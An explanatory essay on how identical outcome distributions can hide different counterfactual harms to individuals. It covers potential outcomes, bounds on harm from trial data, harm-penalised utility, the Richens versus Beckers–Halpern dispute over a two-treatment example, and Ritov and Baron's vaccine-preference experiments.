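# Cases where the same outcome statistics hide different harms to individuals

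## What outcome statistics record and what they leave out

Doctors, regulators and statisticians mostly judge an action by its outcome distribution, meaning the proportions of people who live, die, recover or lose money when a population gets that action. Clinical trials estimate an outcome distribution for each treatment they test. But an outcome distribution doesn't record which person gets which outcome, so two actions can have exactly the same distribution and affect individuals quite differently. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients die without treatment.

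- Drug A has no effect, and the same 30 die.
- Drug B cures those 30 and kills 30 of the other 70.

The death rate is 30 percent either way, so it can't be the reason for saying, as seems natural, that drug B harmed 30 people and drug A harmed none. Writers in causal inference, medical statistics and ethics use pairs of cases like this to argue that measuring harm requires claims about what would have happened to the same person otherwise. Their opponents answer that nobody can observe what would have happened, and that good medical practice doesn't depend on such claims.

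### Potential outcomes and response types

A person's potential outcomes are the outcomes that person would have under each available action. If there are two actions and the outcome is survival, Y₀ is the person's outcome under the usual action and Yₐ is their outcome under the new one, with 1 for living and 0 for dying. We can observe only one of the two, because each person gets only one of the actions. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, illustrates it with a website test in which half of the users shown the old page click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may affect no one, or it may turn every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker. Both possibilities produce the same click rates, so a larger test wouldn't help distinguish them.

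A response type, or principal stratum, is a person's full set of potential outcomes. With two actions and a live-or-die outcome, there are four types. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, call them always survivors, who live either way; never survivors, who die either way; responders, who live only with the new action; and the harmed, who live only without it. The joint distribution is the share of the population in each type. For Drug A, 70 of 100 patients are always survivors and 30 are never survivors. For Drug B, 40 are always survivors, 30 are responders and 30 are harmed. Both drugs have a 70% survival rate with or without treatment, but only Drug B harms anyone. A trial can't distinguish these cases because it gives two numbers, a survival rate for each action, while the joint distribution has three free ones (four shares that sum to one).

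To say anything about the missing number one needs a model of how outcomes come about. The usual tool is the structural causal model, which Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use throughout. It lists the variables of interest and gives each a function that computes its value from its direct causes plus a noise term. The noise stands for whatever the model leaves unobserved about a person, such as an allergy. To predict what an action does to a population, one sets the action by hand, lets the noise vary as it does in that population, and reads off the proportions. To ask what would have happened to one patient who took a drug and died, one narrows the noise to values that fit the death, switches the drug off, and recomputes the outcome with the same noise. The answer about the single patient depends on the functions themselves, and different functions can generate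 identical proportions under every action. (In these models facts about the person settle the outcome, a fixed response; other writers allow a chance response, which chance settles at the moment of acting.)

### Harm as a comparison

Richens and colleagues build on the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off without it.

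To say what would have happened without an action, we need a baseline action to compare it with. Doing nothing is often the right baseline, but not always. If Alice keeps her golf clubs and Bob would have loved to have them, the sensible baseline is that she keeps them, so she has merely failed to benefit him. If the baseline were giving them to him, she would have harmed him by keeping them, which is absurd. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has paid for the clubs in advance, the sensible baseline is handing them over, and she harms him by keeping them. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to the person asking about harm, much as researchers running a trial have to specify its control group, and offer no general method for making it.

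Much of the moral judgment in a harm claim is therefore made in choosing the baseline, before any calculation starts. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) reports that opponents of the counterfactual approach in medicine object on ethical grounds to using "withhold the treatment" as the default.

Another old objection is preemption. Alice robs Bob of his clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. Bob loses them either way, so comparing his outcomes with and without Alice's theft shows no harm, though Alice has obviously harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that we should hold Eve's conduct fixed as it actually was (she stole nothing) and vary only Alice's. But they don't always hold Eve's conduct fixed. If Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice can only spare him by shooting him first, they let Eve's conduct vary and find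 that Alice did him no harm on balance. They model that case with the same causal structure as one where Alice's theft prevents a bigger theft by Eve, yet in the theft case they hold Eve's conduct fixed. In their view, both questions about harm are legitimate, and the context shows which one we mean. That position is coherent, but choosing the question requires a judgement that the formula doesn't contain. The live-or-die cases in medicine mostly avoid this difficulty, since no second agent stands ready to act.

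### Two measures

An interventional measure of harm uses only outcome distributions. In its simplest form, an action does harm if average survival under it, pₐ, is lower than average survival under the baseline, p₀. The test can be applied to a whole population or to any subgroup that can be described in advance. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) define "interventionist harm" as giving a patient a treatment when patients with the same relevant features do worse on it, on average, than without it.

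Counterfactual harm compares each person with that same person under the baseline and then averages the shortfalls. When the outcome is life or death, the average shortfall is just a proportion:

H = P(lives under the baseline, dies under the action)

Counterfactual benefit is the mirror image:

B = P(dies under the baseline, lives under the action)

Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics uses the interventional idea of harm. Physicians may prescribe a new treatment once trials have found it no worse than the old one. H can be positive even when the averages are equal, so a physician can follow the standard of care while giving a treatment that kills some patients who would otherwise have lived. If following the standard of care is all that "do no harm" demands, then "harm" there can't mean counterfactual harm. But someone could equally say that standards of care determine when a physician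 is to blame, given what anyone could have known, and that a patient may be harmed without anyone being to blame.

The two measures are connected by simple arithmetic. The people who live under the action are the always survivors and the responders. The people who live under the baseline are the always survivors and the harmed. Subtract one group from the other and the always survivors cancel, which leaves

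B − H = pₐ − p₀

Sarvet and Stensrud credit this identity to Greenland and Robins (1986). Richens and colleagues prove a general version, in which expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility. Equal survival rates therefore require only that B equal H. Both are 0 for drug A and 0.3 for drug B.

### How much a trial can say about H

A trial does confine H to a range. Put the four response types in a table whose margins are the two survival rates:

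| | Lives under the action | Dies under the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lives under the baseline** | p₀ − H | H | p₀ |
| **Dies under the baseline** | pₐ − p₀ + H | 1 − pₐ − H | 1 − p₀ |
| **Total** | pₐ | 1 − pₐ | 1 |

Once H is in place, the margins determine the other three cells. No cell can be negative. The top left cell then requires H ≤ p₀, the bottom right requires H ≤ 1 − pₐ, and the bottom left requires H ≥ p₀ − pₐ. Together with H ≥ 0 this gives

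max(0, p₀ − pₐ) ≤ H ≤ min(p₀, 1 − pₐ)

Every value in the range fits the trial perfectly, because each one fills the table with legitimate proportions.

Watson and Beckers work through a trial that recurs in this dispute, in which 49 percent of patients recover with treatment and 21 percent without it (read "recovers" for "lives"). The lower limit is max(0, 0.21 − 0.49), which is zero. The upper limit is min(0.21, 0.51), which is 0.21. Here are three populations of 100 patients that would all produce those results, with the middle column rounded:

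| Response type | Treatment harms nobody | Outcomes independent | Harm at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 28 | 39 | 49 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 11 | 21 |
| Recovers neither way | 51 | 40 | 30 |

The drug produces an average gain of 28 recoveries per 100 patients in both columns. In the left-hand column it harms no one, while in the right-hand column it prevents recovery in every patient who would have recovered without it.

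Dividing people into more specific subgroups narrows the range. Kallus shows that one can compute the limits within each subgroup and average them, and that no method gets tighter limits from the same data without further assumptions. In the website example, each page has a 50 percent click rate, so H could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the owner can split the users into two equal groups, one with a 90 percent click rate on both pages and the other with a 10 percent click rate on both. The upper limit is min(0.9, 0.1) in the first group and min(0.1, 0.9) in the second, so H is at most 0.1 overall. The lower limit rises above zero if a subgroup's results get worse under the change, even if the overall average stays the same. The range shrinks to a single point only if, in practically every subgroup, at least one of the two actions gives everyone the same outcome, and few medical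 predictors divide patients nearly that well.

Recording more of what happens between treatment and outcome may not determine H either. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) considers software that simulates patients. Each treatment puts a simulated patient into one of three health states with equal probability, and the risk of a bad outcome is one half in every state. Two simulators can agree on the complete table of states and outcomes for both treatments, yet one can have H = 0 and the other H = 1/3. In the simulator with H = 0, a patient could, for instance, reach the same state under either treatment and so have the same outcome. In the simulator with H = 1/3, switching treatments moves every patient to a different state, where that patient's outcome may differ. The two risks alone would allow an H of up to 1/2. Assuming that treatment affects the outcome only through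 the health state narrows that range but doesn't determine H.

### Putting a price on harm

Suppose somebody knows H, or is willing to assume a value. Richens and colleagues propose to feed it into decisions through a harm-penalised utility, which is ordinary utility minus a penalty for counterfactual harm. Its expected value is

E[U] − λH

where λ is the harm aversion, the extra weight that harm gets over an equal benefit. With λ = 0 the rule ignores the distinction between harming and failing to help, and it maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.

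If utility is survival, the action scores pₐ − λH. The baseline scores p₀, because nobody can be worse off under the baseline than under the baseline. The action wins when pₐ − p₀ exceeds λH. Replace pₐ − p₀ by B − H, move H across, and the condition becomes

B > (1 + λ)H

With λ = 2, an action has to save more than three people for each person it kills to be better than doing nothing. The same exchange rate applies when comparing two actions other than the baseline, so the more harmful one has to bring at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit for each extra unit of harm. Drug B, with B = H = 0.3, is worse than doing nothing for every positive λ, and drug A ties with doing nothing.

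Sarvet and Stensrud question whether harm should carry an extra penalty, λ, at all. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient it would rescue. A positive λ places more value on the withholding, because the rule treats giving the drug as an action and withholding it as inaction. This gives no new reason to accept the penalty to anyone who doesn't already think that killing is worse than letting die.

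A further problem is that H is unknown in practice. In the trial with recovery rates of 49 and 21 percent, λ = 2 requires H to be below 0.28/2 = 0.14, but the data are consistent with any value up to 0.21, so the rule can't settle whether to treat. Watson and Beckers calculate that the trial alone justifies treatment only for λ up to about 1.33. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit in place of H, which guarantees that no accepted action breaks the chosen exchange rate. But at λ = 2 the treatment would then score 0.49 − 0.42 = 0.07 against 0.21 for no treatment, and a physician would refuse 28 extra recoveries per 100 patients because of a harm that may be zero.

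Koch and Imai show that a well-run trial can determine how a loss function ranks actions only if the function is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. The harm penalty contains the product Y₀(1 − Yₐ), which can't be written as such a sum. They also prove that, with only two actions, any loss that can be written this way ranks them exactly as some loss based on realised outcomes would. So in a choice between two actions, a harm penalty that ranks them differently from every loss based on realised outcomes will always need assumptions from outside the trial. With three or more actions, some losses that depend on unrealised outcomes also give rankings that no loss based on realised outcomes would, but a trial can still determine those rankings.

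### Who the victims are and how they became victims

H includes one thing that an outcome distribution omits, the same person's outcome under another action, but it doesn't identify who is harmed. Suppose two road schemes each kill ten people who would otherwise have lived, but in different towns. The schemes have the same death rate and the same H, because both measures average over people without recording who they are. Anyone who cares which people a scheme hurts, perhaps because the last three schemes all harmed the same town, needs information that neither measure provides.

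Even a full list of the victims' names would omit how they were selected. Say a commander needs one of a hundred soldiers for a fatal job and can either draw lots or pick someone. One soldier dies either way, possibly the same one. The two methods differ in the individual risks, meaning each named person's probability of getting hurt. Every soldier's risk is one in a hundred if the commander draws lots, but if he has already picked someone, that soldier is certain to die and the others' risk is zero.

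The cases in this literature vary different things that outcome statistics leave out. In Richens and colleagues' main example, two treatments have the same 80 percent recovery rate but differ in what would have happened without treatment to the patients who die. Other cases keep the total loss the same but change who bears it, and lottery cases change how someone comes to bear it.

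## Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues open their paper with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 has a 60 percent chance of curing a patient and otherwise does nothing. Treatment 2 has an 80 percent chance of curing a patient and a 20 percent chance of killing them. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80 percent, because treatment 1 cures 60 patients in 100 and half of the other 40 recover without help.

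Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because treatment 2 sometimes kills patients who would have lived without it, and treatment 1 never does. They cite no source for the claim about doctors, and the experiments on this sort of preference mostly concern vaccines and air bags. The example is probably best read as an appeal to the reader's own reaction. Even critics who reject their analysis agree that treatment 1 is less harmful.

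### The model behind the numbers

The short description doesn't specify which patients treatment 2 kills, so it isn't enough to determine the amount of counterfactual harm. In an appendix, Richens and colleagues add this detail with a structural causal model in which three hidden traits determine what happens to each patient.

- Half of all patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment.
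- 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, which has no effect on them.
- 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them.

The traits are independent, so a robust patient is as likely to be allergic as anyone else. An untreated patient recovers if robust. A patient on treatment 1 recovers if robust or not resistant. On treatment 2 only the allergy matters. Here is how 100 patients divide:

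| Patients | Number | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40 | lives | lives | lives |
| Robust, allergic | 10 | lives | lives | dies |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24 | dies | lives | lives |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6 | dies | lives | dies |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16 | dies | dies | lives |
| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4 | dies | dies | dies |

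All patients given Treatment 1 recover except those who are both resistant and not robust, so its recovery rate is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. All patients given Treatment 2 recover except those who are allergic, so its recovery rate is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

With no treatment as the baseline action, treatment 1 has a counterfactual harm H of zero, because no robust patient dies on it. Treatment 2 kills the patients who are both robust and allergic, so H = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The benefit B comes from curing patients who aren't robust, and is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for treatment 2. Per hundred patients, treatment 2 therefore cures ten more than treatment 1 but kills ten who would have recovered without treatment. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which matches the rise in the recovery rate from 50 to 80 percent.

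Richens and colleagues also define harm for a patient whose outcome we already know. If a patient dies on treatment 1, the chance that they would have lived untreated is zero. If a patient dies on treatment 2, that chance is 0.1/0.2, or one half, because half of the patients who die on treatment 2 would have died of the disease anyway.

Under the harm-penalised utility, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 ranks higher for any positive harm aversion λ. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less counterfactual harm, and treatment 2 meets this definition.

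### What the recovery rates allow

A trial of these treatments would show recovery rates of 50 percent without treatment and 80 percent with either drug. For both treatments, the lower limit on H is then max(0, 0.5 − 0.8) = 0 and the upper limit is min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2. The trial results would be the same if the ranking by harm were reversed, so that treatment 1 saved all 50 patients who would otherwise die but killed 20 of the other 50, and treatment 2 harmed no one.

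The verdict therefore depends on assumptions about how the drugs work. For treatment 2, H is 0.1 only if the allergy is independent of robustness. If only robust patients had the allergy, H would be 0.2, and if only the others had it, H would be zero. In all three cases, the drug kills 20 percent of patients. For treatment 1, H is zero on the assumption that the drug either cures the patient or does nothing. If we instead assumed, as the model in effect does for treatment 2, that a patient's outcome on the drug is independent of their outcome without it, treatment 1 would have H = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same as treatment 2.

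An analyst who relies only on the trial has no reason to prefer treatment 1, though biological knowledge might well justify the claim that a drug either cures or does nothing. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) defends using only the lower limit, on the grounds that one can determine whether there is harm without knowing its exact amount. It also proves that a counterfactual analysis done this way detects harm in exactly the cases where an ordinary comparison of outcome distributions would. Here the lower limit is zero for both treatments and both beat no treatment by 30 points, so neither method would detect harm.

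### Could a score based on outcomes do the same job?

An easy way to favour treatment 1 without counterfactuals is to score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. If a death after treatment 2 scores −λ/2 instead of 0, the treatment's average score is 0.8 − 0.2 × λ/2 = 0.8 − 0.1λ, the same as with the harm penalty.

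Richens and colleagues object that such a score suits only the circumstances it was designed for. Their Theorem 4 covers any objective that can be computed from the patient's circumstances, the action and the outcome. It applies whenever there are at least two actions besides the baseline and, for any two of the three, the best possible result of one is better than the worst possible result of the other. They prove that, for every such objective, some change in how outcomes come about would make maximising the objective lead to a strictly harmful choice. The proof uses pairs of situations with identical outcome distributions but different amounts of harm. The objective ranks the actions the same way in both situations, so its ranking must be wrong in one of them, and collecting new data after the change wouldn't help. They conclude that standard machine learning algorithms, which maximise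 objectives of this kind, can't reliably avoid harm.

The theorem is correct under its own assumptions, but it supports the harm penalty less strongly than it seems to. The penalty can also give wrong results unless someone supplies the right causal model for each situation. And a reader who doesn't accept counterfactual harm as the measure of harm has no reason to regard the choices in question as mistakes.

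### Sixteen percent against twenty

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) agree that treatment 1 is less harmful but disagree about how much harm each treatment does. In the current, expanded version of their paper, they calculate that treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 percent.

They replace the baseline action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which a person can count as harmed. They set this level at being cured because such effective treatments exist. A treatment then harms a patient if the patient ends up below that level and the treatment, rather than some available alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. That alternative can be the other drug, so treatment 1 can harm patients who would have done better on treatment 2.

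Twenty patients in 100 die on treatment 1, all of them resistant and not robust. Sixteen of them (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients) aren't allergic and would have survived on treatment 2, so Beckers and colleagues count treatment 1 as the cause of their deaths. The other four are allergic and would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 1 played no part in their deaths, so it didn't harm them.

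Twenty patients also die on treatment 2, all of them allergic. Ten would have lived untreated, and six more would have lived on treatment 1. The other four are the same patients as before who would have died anyway, but this time Beckers and colleagues count them as harmed, because the drug killed them before the disease could.

The definition of causation in their companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), helps explain why that matters. If Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him, the but-for test wrongly implies that the heart attack didn't cause his death, because he would have died anyway. This is preemption again, as in Alice's theft of the golf clubs, and Halpern's definition handles it much as Richens and colleagues handle the theft. We hold fixed that the cannonball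 didn't kill Batman, who was already dead, and take away the heart attack. He then lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, the disease didn't kill the four patients on treatment 2. If we hold that fixed and take away the drug, they live. We can't apply the same reasoning to treatment 1, because there the disease did kill the patients who died.

The gap between 16 and 20 therefore consists entirely of four patients whom no available option could have saved. If we count only deaths that another option would have prevented, we get total deaths minus the patients who die under every option, which is 16 for both treatments. Any two treatments with the same death rate will tie on this count. To distinguish them, Beckers and colleagues need the idea that a drug can harm a patient by killing them when they were about to die anyway.

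### The three complaints

Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues

- use the but-for test of causation,
- compare each treatment only with no treatment, when they should compare all three options at once, and
- take the outcome without treatment as the default.

A little arithmetic can separate the first two complaints. The table shows the number of patients harmed per 100, still using being cured as the default utility. The top left and bottom right cells contain the two published answers, and the other two follow from the same six groups of patients.

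| | Compared with no treatment only | Compared with every option |
|---|---|---|
| **But-for test** | Treatment 1: 0, treatment 2: 10 | Treatment 1: 16, treatment 2: 16 |
| **Halpern's definition** | Treatment 1: 0, treatment 2: 20 | Treatment 1: 16, treatment 2: 20 |

The third complaint matters most. If we set each patient's default at what would have happened to them without treatment, someone who would have died untreated can't end up below that level. No drug can then harm them, whichever causal test we use and however many options we compare, and all four cells go back to 0 and 10. The disputes over causation and comparisons change the count only if we already accept that patients who would die untreated have a claim to more than death.

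Beckers and colleagues defend that view by pointing out that, if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They infer that leaving patients untreated would be preferable to treatment 2, which is contrary to medical practice. That follows for a doctor who only wants to minimise harm, but the rule that Richens and colleagues propose also counts recoveries. No treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 2 is better for any λ below 3. Above 3 the objection is fair, because the rule ranks no treatment above treatment 2 even though 30 more patients in every 100 die without treatment. On the other way of counting, treating nobody harms 46 patients in 100, which is everyone who dies untreated except the four who would die anyway.

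Richens and colleagues answered earlier versions of these complaints in their appendices. They say that the default is only a baseline for comparison, and that they never claimed it was harmless or morally right. If treatment 1 didn't exist, treatment 2 might be the best thing a doctor could do, and H would still be 0.1. The choice of baseline also matters in the companion paper's case of a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious default is to prescribe the medicine, in which case the doctor would have done no harm. Richens and colleagues discuss a patient who dies of the allergy after a doctor follows guidelines and gives treatment 2. They say the right baseline is no treatment, because someone who asks whether the treatment harmed this patient wants to know what it did to them. If the guidelines require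 treatment 1 and the doctor gives nothing, the natural baseline is treatment 1, and the doctor's neglect has an expected harm of 0.3.

Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the baseline, and Beckers and colleagues give none for choosing a default utility, so neither group has a formula that settles the third complaint.

Richens and colleagues object to comparing every option because it judges each patient's treatment against the best one for that particular patient. They accept that this might suit a doctor who could see patients' hidden traits. Such a doctor would give treatment 2 to the 80 patients who aren't allergic to it and treatment 1 to the rest, and would lose only the four whom neither drug can save. The 16 extra deaths under either drug happen because doctors can't tell which patients are allergic. For ordinary medicines, though, Richens and colleagues say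 the standard comparison is with a placebo or control group. If a drug works less well than its rival in some group of patients, people usually call it less effective for them, and call it harmful only if it does worse than no treatment. Another problem is that if the maker of treatment 2 withdrew it from sale, the number of patients counted as harmed by treatment 1 would drop from 16 to zero, although treatment 1 and its effects would be the same.

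Richens and colleagues argue against Halpern's definition with the case of a drowning soldier. His officer could attempt a rescue, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching the river. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Halpern's test allows the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire to be held fixed, and the soldier would then have survived a rescue attempt. The test therefore counts the officer's decision as a cause of the death, and as a harm if the default utility is higher than the utility of dying. Richens and colleagues find this absurd because no decision by the officer could have saved the soldier. They conclude that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

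The example counts against treating every cause of a bad outcome as a harm, but it's less clear that it helps with the doomed four. The officer didn't shoot anyone, while treatment 2 killed those patients. Someone could excuse the officer and still say that the drug harmed all 20 people it killed.

### Changing the case

The original example combines several differences between the treatments, and one can change them separately. The three variants below are not in the papers.

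In the first variant, the hospital records the cause of death. The published example has only two outcomes, recovery and death. With three outcomes, the results per 100 patients look like this:

| | Recovered | Died of the disease | Died of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment 1** | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| **Treatment 2** | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Now the outcome distributions differ, and a doctor can prefer treatment 1 just by giving more weight to deaths from the drug. Richens and colleagues explain the ethical difference by saying that in one case the doctor causes the deaths and in the other the disease does. If that's the reason for the preference, the example supports recording outcomes in more detail, but gives much weaker support to the claim that we need to know what would have happened to the same person otherwise.

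Recording the cause of death also avoids an objection by Sarvet and Stensrud. They expect defenders of counterfactual harm to say that not all deaths are equal, and reply that patients never learn their own response type except under extreme circumstances. So nobody can directly observe how well a policy did on a scale that depends on response types. But a post-mortem could show that an allergic reaction killed a patient. It couldn't show whether that patient was robust, and only robust patients count towards H.

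The counterfactual account still has an advantage where the drug leaves no trace. Suppose treatment 2 weakened some robust patients so that the disease killed them. The hospital would put the same cause on every death certificate, even though those patients died because of the drug. So the objection works against the example Richens and colleagues give, in which an allergy kills the patients, but not against others they could have chosen.

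In the second variant, the allergy occurs only in patients who aren't robust. Treatment 2 still has an 80 percent recovery rate, but the 20 patients in 100 it kills would all have died of the disease without treatment. H falls to zero and B to 0.3, the same as for treatment 1, so the harm-penalised scores are equal at every λ. Treatment 2 no longer leaves any patient worse off than no treatment would, so a doctor who still prefers treatment 1 must have a different reason.

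Many people would probably still hesitate, because 20 patients die from something the doctor gave them. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it, and they think the drone harmed the refugees. Their way of counting harm would also distinguish the two treatments in this variant. If resistance and the allergy are independent among the patients who aren't robust, eight patients die under every option, and the method counts 12 patients as harmed by treatment 1 and 20 as harmed by treatment 2.

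Richens and colleagues could get a similar answer with the method they use for thefts, where they hold the second thief's conduct fixed. Here they would hold fixed the fact that the disease didn't kill the patient, and treatment 2 would then directly harm all 20. But this method would also give 20 in the original case, not the 10 they report. They would have to explain why they should measure the drug's total effect in one case and its direct effect in the other.

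Other people may no longer prefer treatment 1 in this variant, because nobody who dies after taking treatment 2 would have survived without treatment. That reaction fits counterfactual harm and is the clearest support the example can offer for it. Patients who care only about surviving have no reason to prefer either drug in any of these versions, since their chance of survival is 80 percent with both. A preference for treatment 1 has to come from caring about how the death would happen, or from the position of the doctor who would cause it.

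The third variant makes treatment 1 worse. In the original case the recovery rates tie, so even a very slight dislike of harm decides the matter. Raise the share of patients who are resistant to treatment 1 from 40 to 60 percent, and its recovery rate falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Treatment 2 still scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. At λ = 1 the two are level, so the rule is indifferent between 70 percent recovery with no harm and 80 percent recovery with ten people harmed. Choosing treatment 1 would now mean ten more deaths per hundred. Other values of λ give other break-even points:

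| Harm aversion λ | Recovery rate at which treatment 1 ties with treatment 2 | Extra deaths per 100 on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 1 |
| 1 | 70% | 10 |
| 2 | 60% | 20 |
| 3 | 50% | 30 |

In the last row, treatment 1 has no effect. If we minimise harm as Beckers and colleagues count it, the break-even point is 75 percent. At that rate, 25 of every 100 patients die on treatment 1. Five of them would have died under every option, which leaves 20, the same number that treatment 2 harms.

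The one example with real data in Richens and colleagues is also close to a tie. They used a published model of how symptoms respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, based on a meta-analysis of randomised trials. Harm here means that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have with no drug. The average effect is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. Just below that dose the average effect hardly changes while harm falls steeply, so in the model a lower dose can remove 90 percent of the harm at a cost of 2 percent of the effect. Even at λ = 100 the best dose is still 17.3 mg. If the model is right, hardly anyone would refuse that trade, including people who give harm very little extra weight. (The harm figures depend on the model's assumptions about individual patients, as they do in the invented example.)

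So if someone prefers treatment 1 when the recovery rates are equal, we learn very little about how much weight they give to harm. To find out, we would have to keep lowering treatment 1's recovery rate until they switch. Someone who switches to treatment 2 as soon as treatment 1 falls to 79 percent has a λ of at most 0.1, and uses harm as little more than a tie-breaker.

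## Vaccines and air bags that cause some of the deaths

Psychologists have run experiments similar to the treatment example, mostly with students as subjects and vaccines instead of the two drugs. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, describe a real case with two polio vaccines. The Sabin vaccine occasionally caused polio, while the Salk vaccine sometimes failed to prevent it. Ritov and Baron considered the Sabin vaccine safer overall, yet courts had held its producer liable for the cases it caused, and nobody had sued the producer of the Salk vaccine.

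Someone who prefers the vaccine that fails to the vaccine that kills could have any of four reasons:

- They mind harm done by acting more than harm from not acting, a tendency that psychologists call omission bias.
- They mind harm from something they trusted to protect them (betrayal aversion).
- They dislike a particular cause of death, such as side effects.
- They mind that the victim would otherwise have lived.

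Counterfactual harm measures only the last of these. In ordinary life all four usually occur together, so we can't learn much about H from an experiment unless it separates them.

### Children who would have died anyway

Ritov and Baron asked 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, "not necessarily the same ones who would die from the disease". The students saw a table of vaccine death rates from 0 to 9 in 10,000, with the net fall in deaths at each rate. They gave the highest rate they thought the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Anyone who only counts deaths should answer 9, because even then the programme saves one child in 10,000. Nine percent of the students answered 9 or more, 57 percent gave a figure between 1 and 8, and 23 percent would tolerate no deaths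 from side effects.

In another version, the students had to suppose that the side effects would kill only children whom the disease would have killed. Now 47 percent accepted a rate of 9. Of all the students, 68 percent tolerated a higher rate than before, and 4 percent tolerated a lower one.

The two versions have identical outcome distributions. At the top rate, 9 children in 10,000 die with the vaccine and 10 without it, which is consistent with any H from 0 to 9 in 10,000. H is 0 in the second version. In the first, it is almost exactly 9 in 10,000 if the two risks are independent, because nearly every child whom the vaccine kills would have survived without it. The government action, the trusted vaccine and the cause of death are also the same in both versions, so the first three reasons can't easily explain why the answers changed. That change is the best experimental evidence here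 that people care about counterfactual harm.

This evidence is imperfect, partly because the second version also told students that the net decrease represented actual lives saved, which may have helped some of them understand the first version's table. About half still didn't accept the top rate, although a harm-penalised rule would accept it at any λ when H is zero. Some students thought that the government had no right to compel vaccination. Others may have objected to the vaccine killing a child even if the child would have died anyway. Cost doesn't seem to have mattered, because the answers hardly changed when the price rose from $2 to $10 per child.

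### A vaccine that fails against a vaccine that kills

In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron asked 28 students to imagine a flu that kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and dropped four who had misunderstood the task. The students gave the highest overall death rate among vaccinated children at which they would vaccinate their own one-year-old, and the highest at which they would support a law requiring vaccination. These are the average answers, per 10,000, for three of the eight versions:

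| What kills vaccinated children | Would they have lived unvaccinated? | Limit for own child | Limit for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Nearly all | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Flu that the vaccine gave them | Nearly all | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Flu that the vaccine failed to prevent | No | 7.1 | 6.8 |

The first and third rows closely resemble the treatment example, because giving either vaccine is an action, and one vaccine kills while the other sometimes fails. Ten of the 24 students accepted a higher death rate from the vaccine that fails, one accepted only a lower rate, and 13 treated the two alike. So the preference that Richens and colleagues attribute to doctors appeared in fewer than half of this small group.

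Dislike of side effects as a cause of death doesn't explain much of the reluctance to vaccinate. When the vaccine killed by giving children the flu, seven students became less willing to vaccinate and three became more willing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second and third rows have the same cause of death, yet the average limits for the student's own child differ by almost two deaths in 10,000. Ritov and Baron report no significance test for that pair. In the third row, however, the vaccine no longer causes the deaths and the victims would have died without it, and only the experiment with the doomed children separates these two changes.

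For any given answer, the total number of deaths is the same in all three rows. But Ritov and Baron asked people for thresholds, not for a choice between two vaccines with the same death rate. In the other experiments on deaths described below, one option is always safer overall. So no experiment in this literature tests the exact tie in the treatment example.

### Effects that H doesn't capture

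Ritov and Baron also told students that only 100 in 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects, that no test could identify them, and that the overall risk was unchanged. The average limit for the student's own child fell from 5.5 to about 4.4, and to 3.2 when students learned that a chemical in the child's body determined susceptibility. The death rate and H are the same in all these versions, so some people are responding to something that neither one measures.

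To test whether parents assume the worst and picture their own child in the risk group, Ritov and Baron gave 40 more students cases that varied the group's size and the death rate inside it. They found no sign that a deadlier group made people more reluctant. They conclude that when we know we are missing information, we want to get it before acting, even when we can't. A dislike of uneven individual risks, where a few children carry all the danger, doesn't seem to explain the reluctance either. A risk group for the flu is just as uneven, and it had no reliable effect on the answers.

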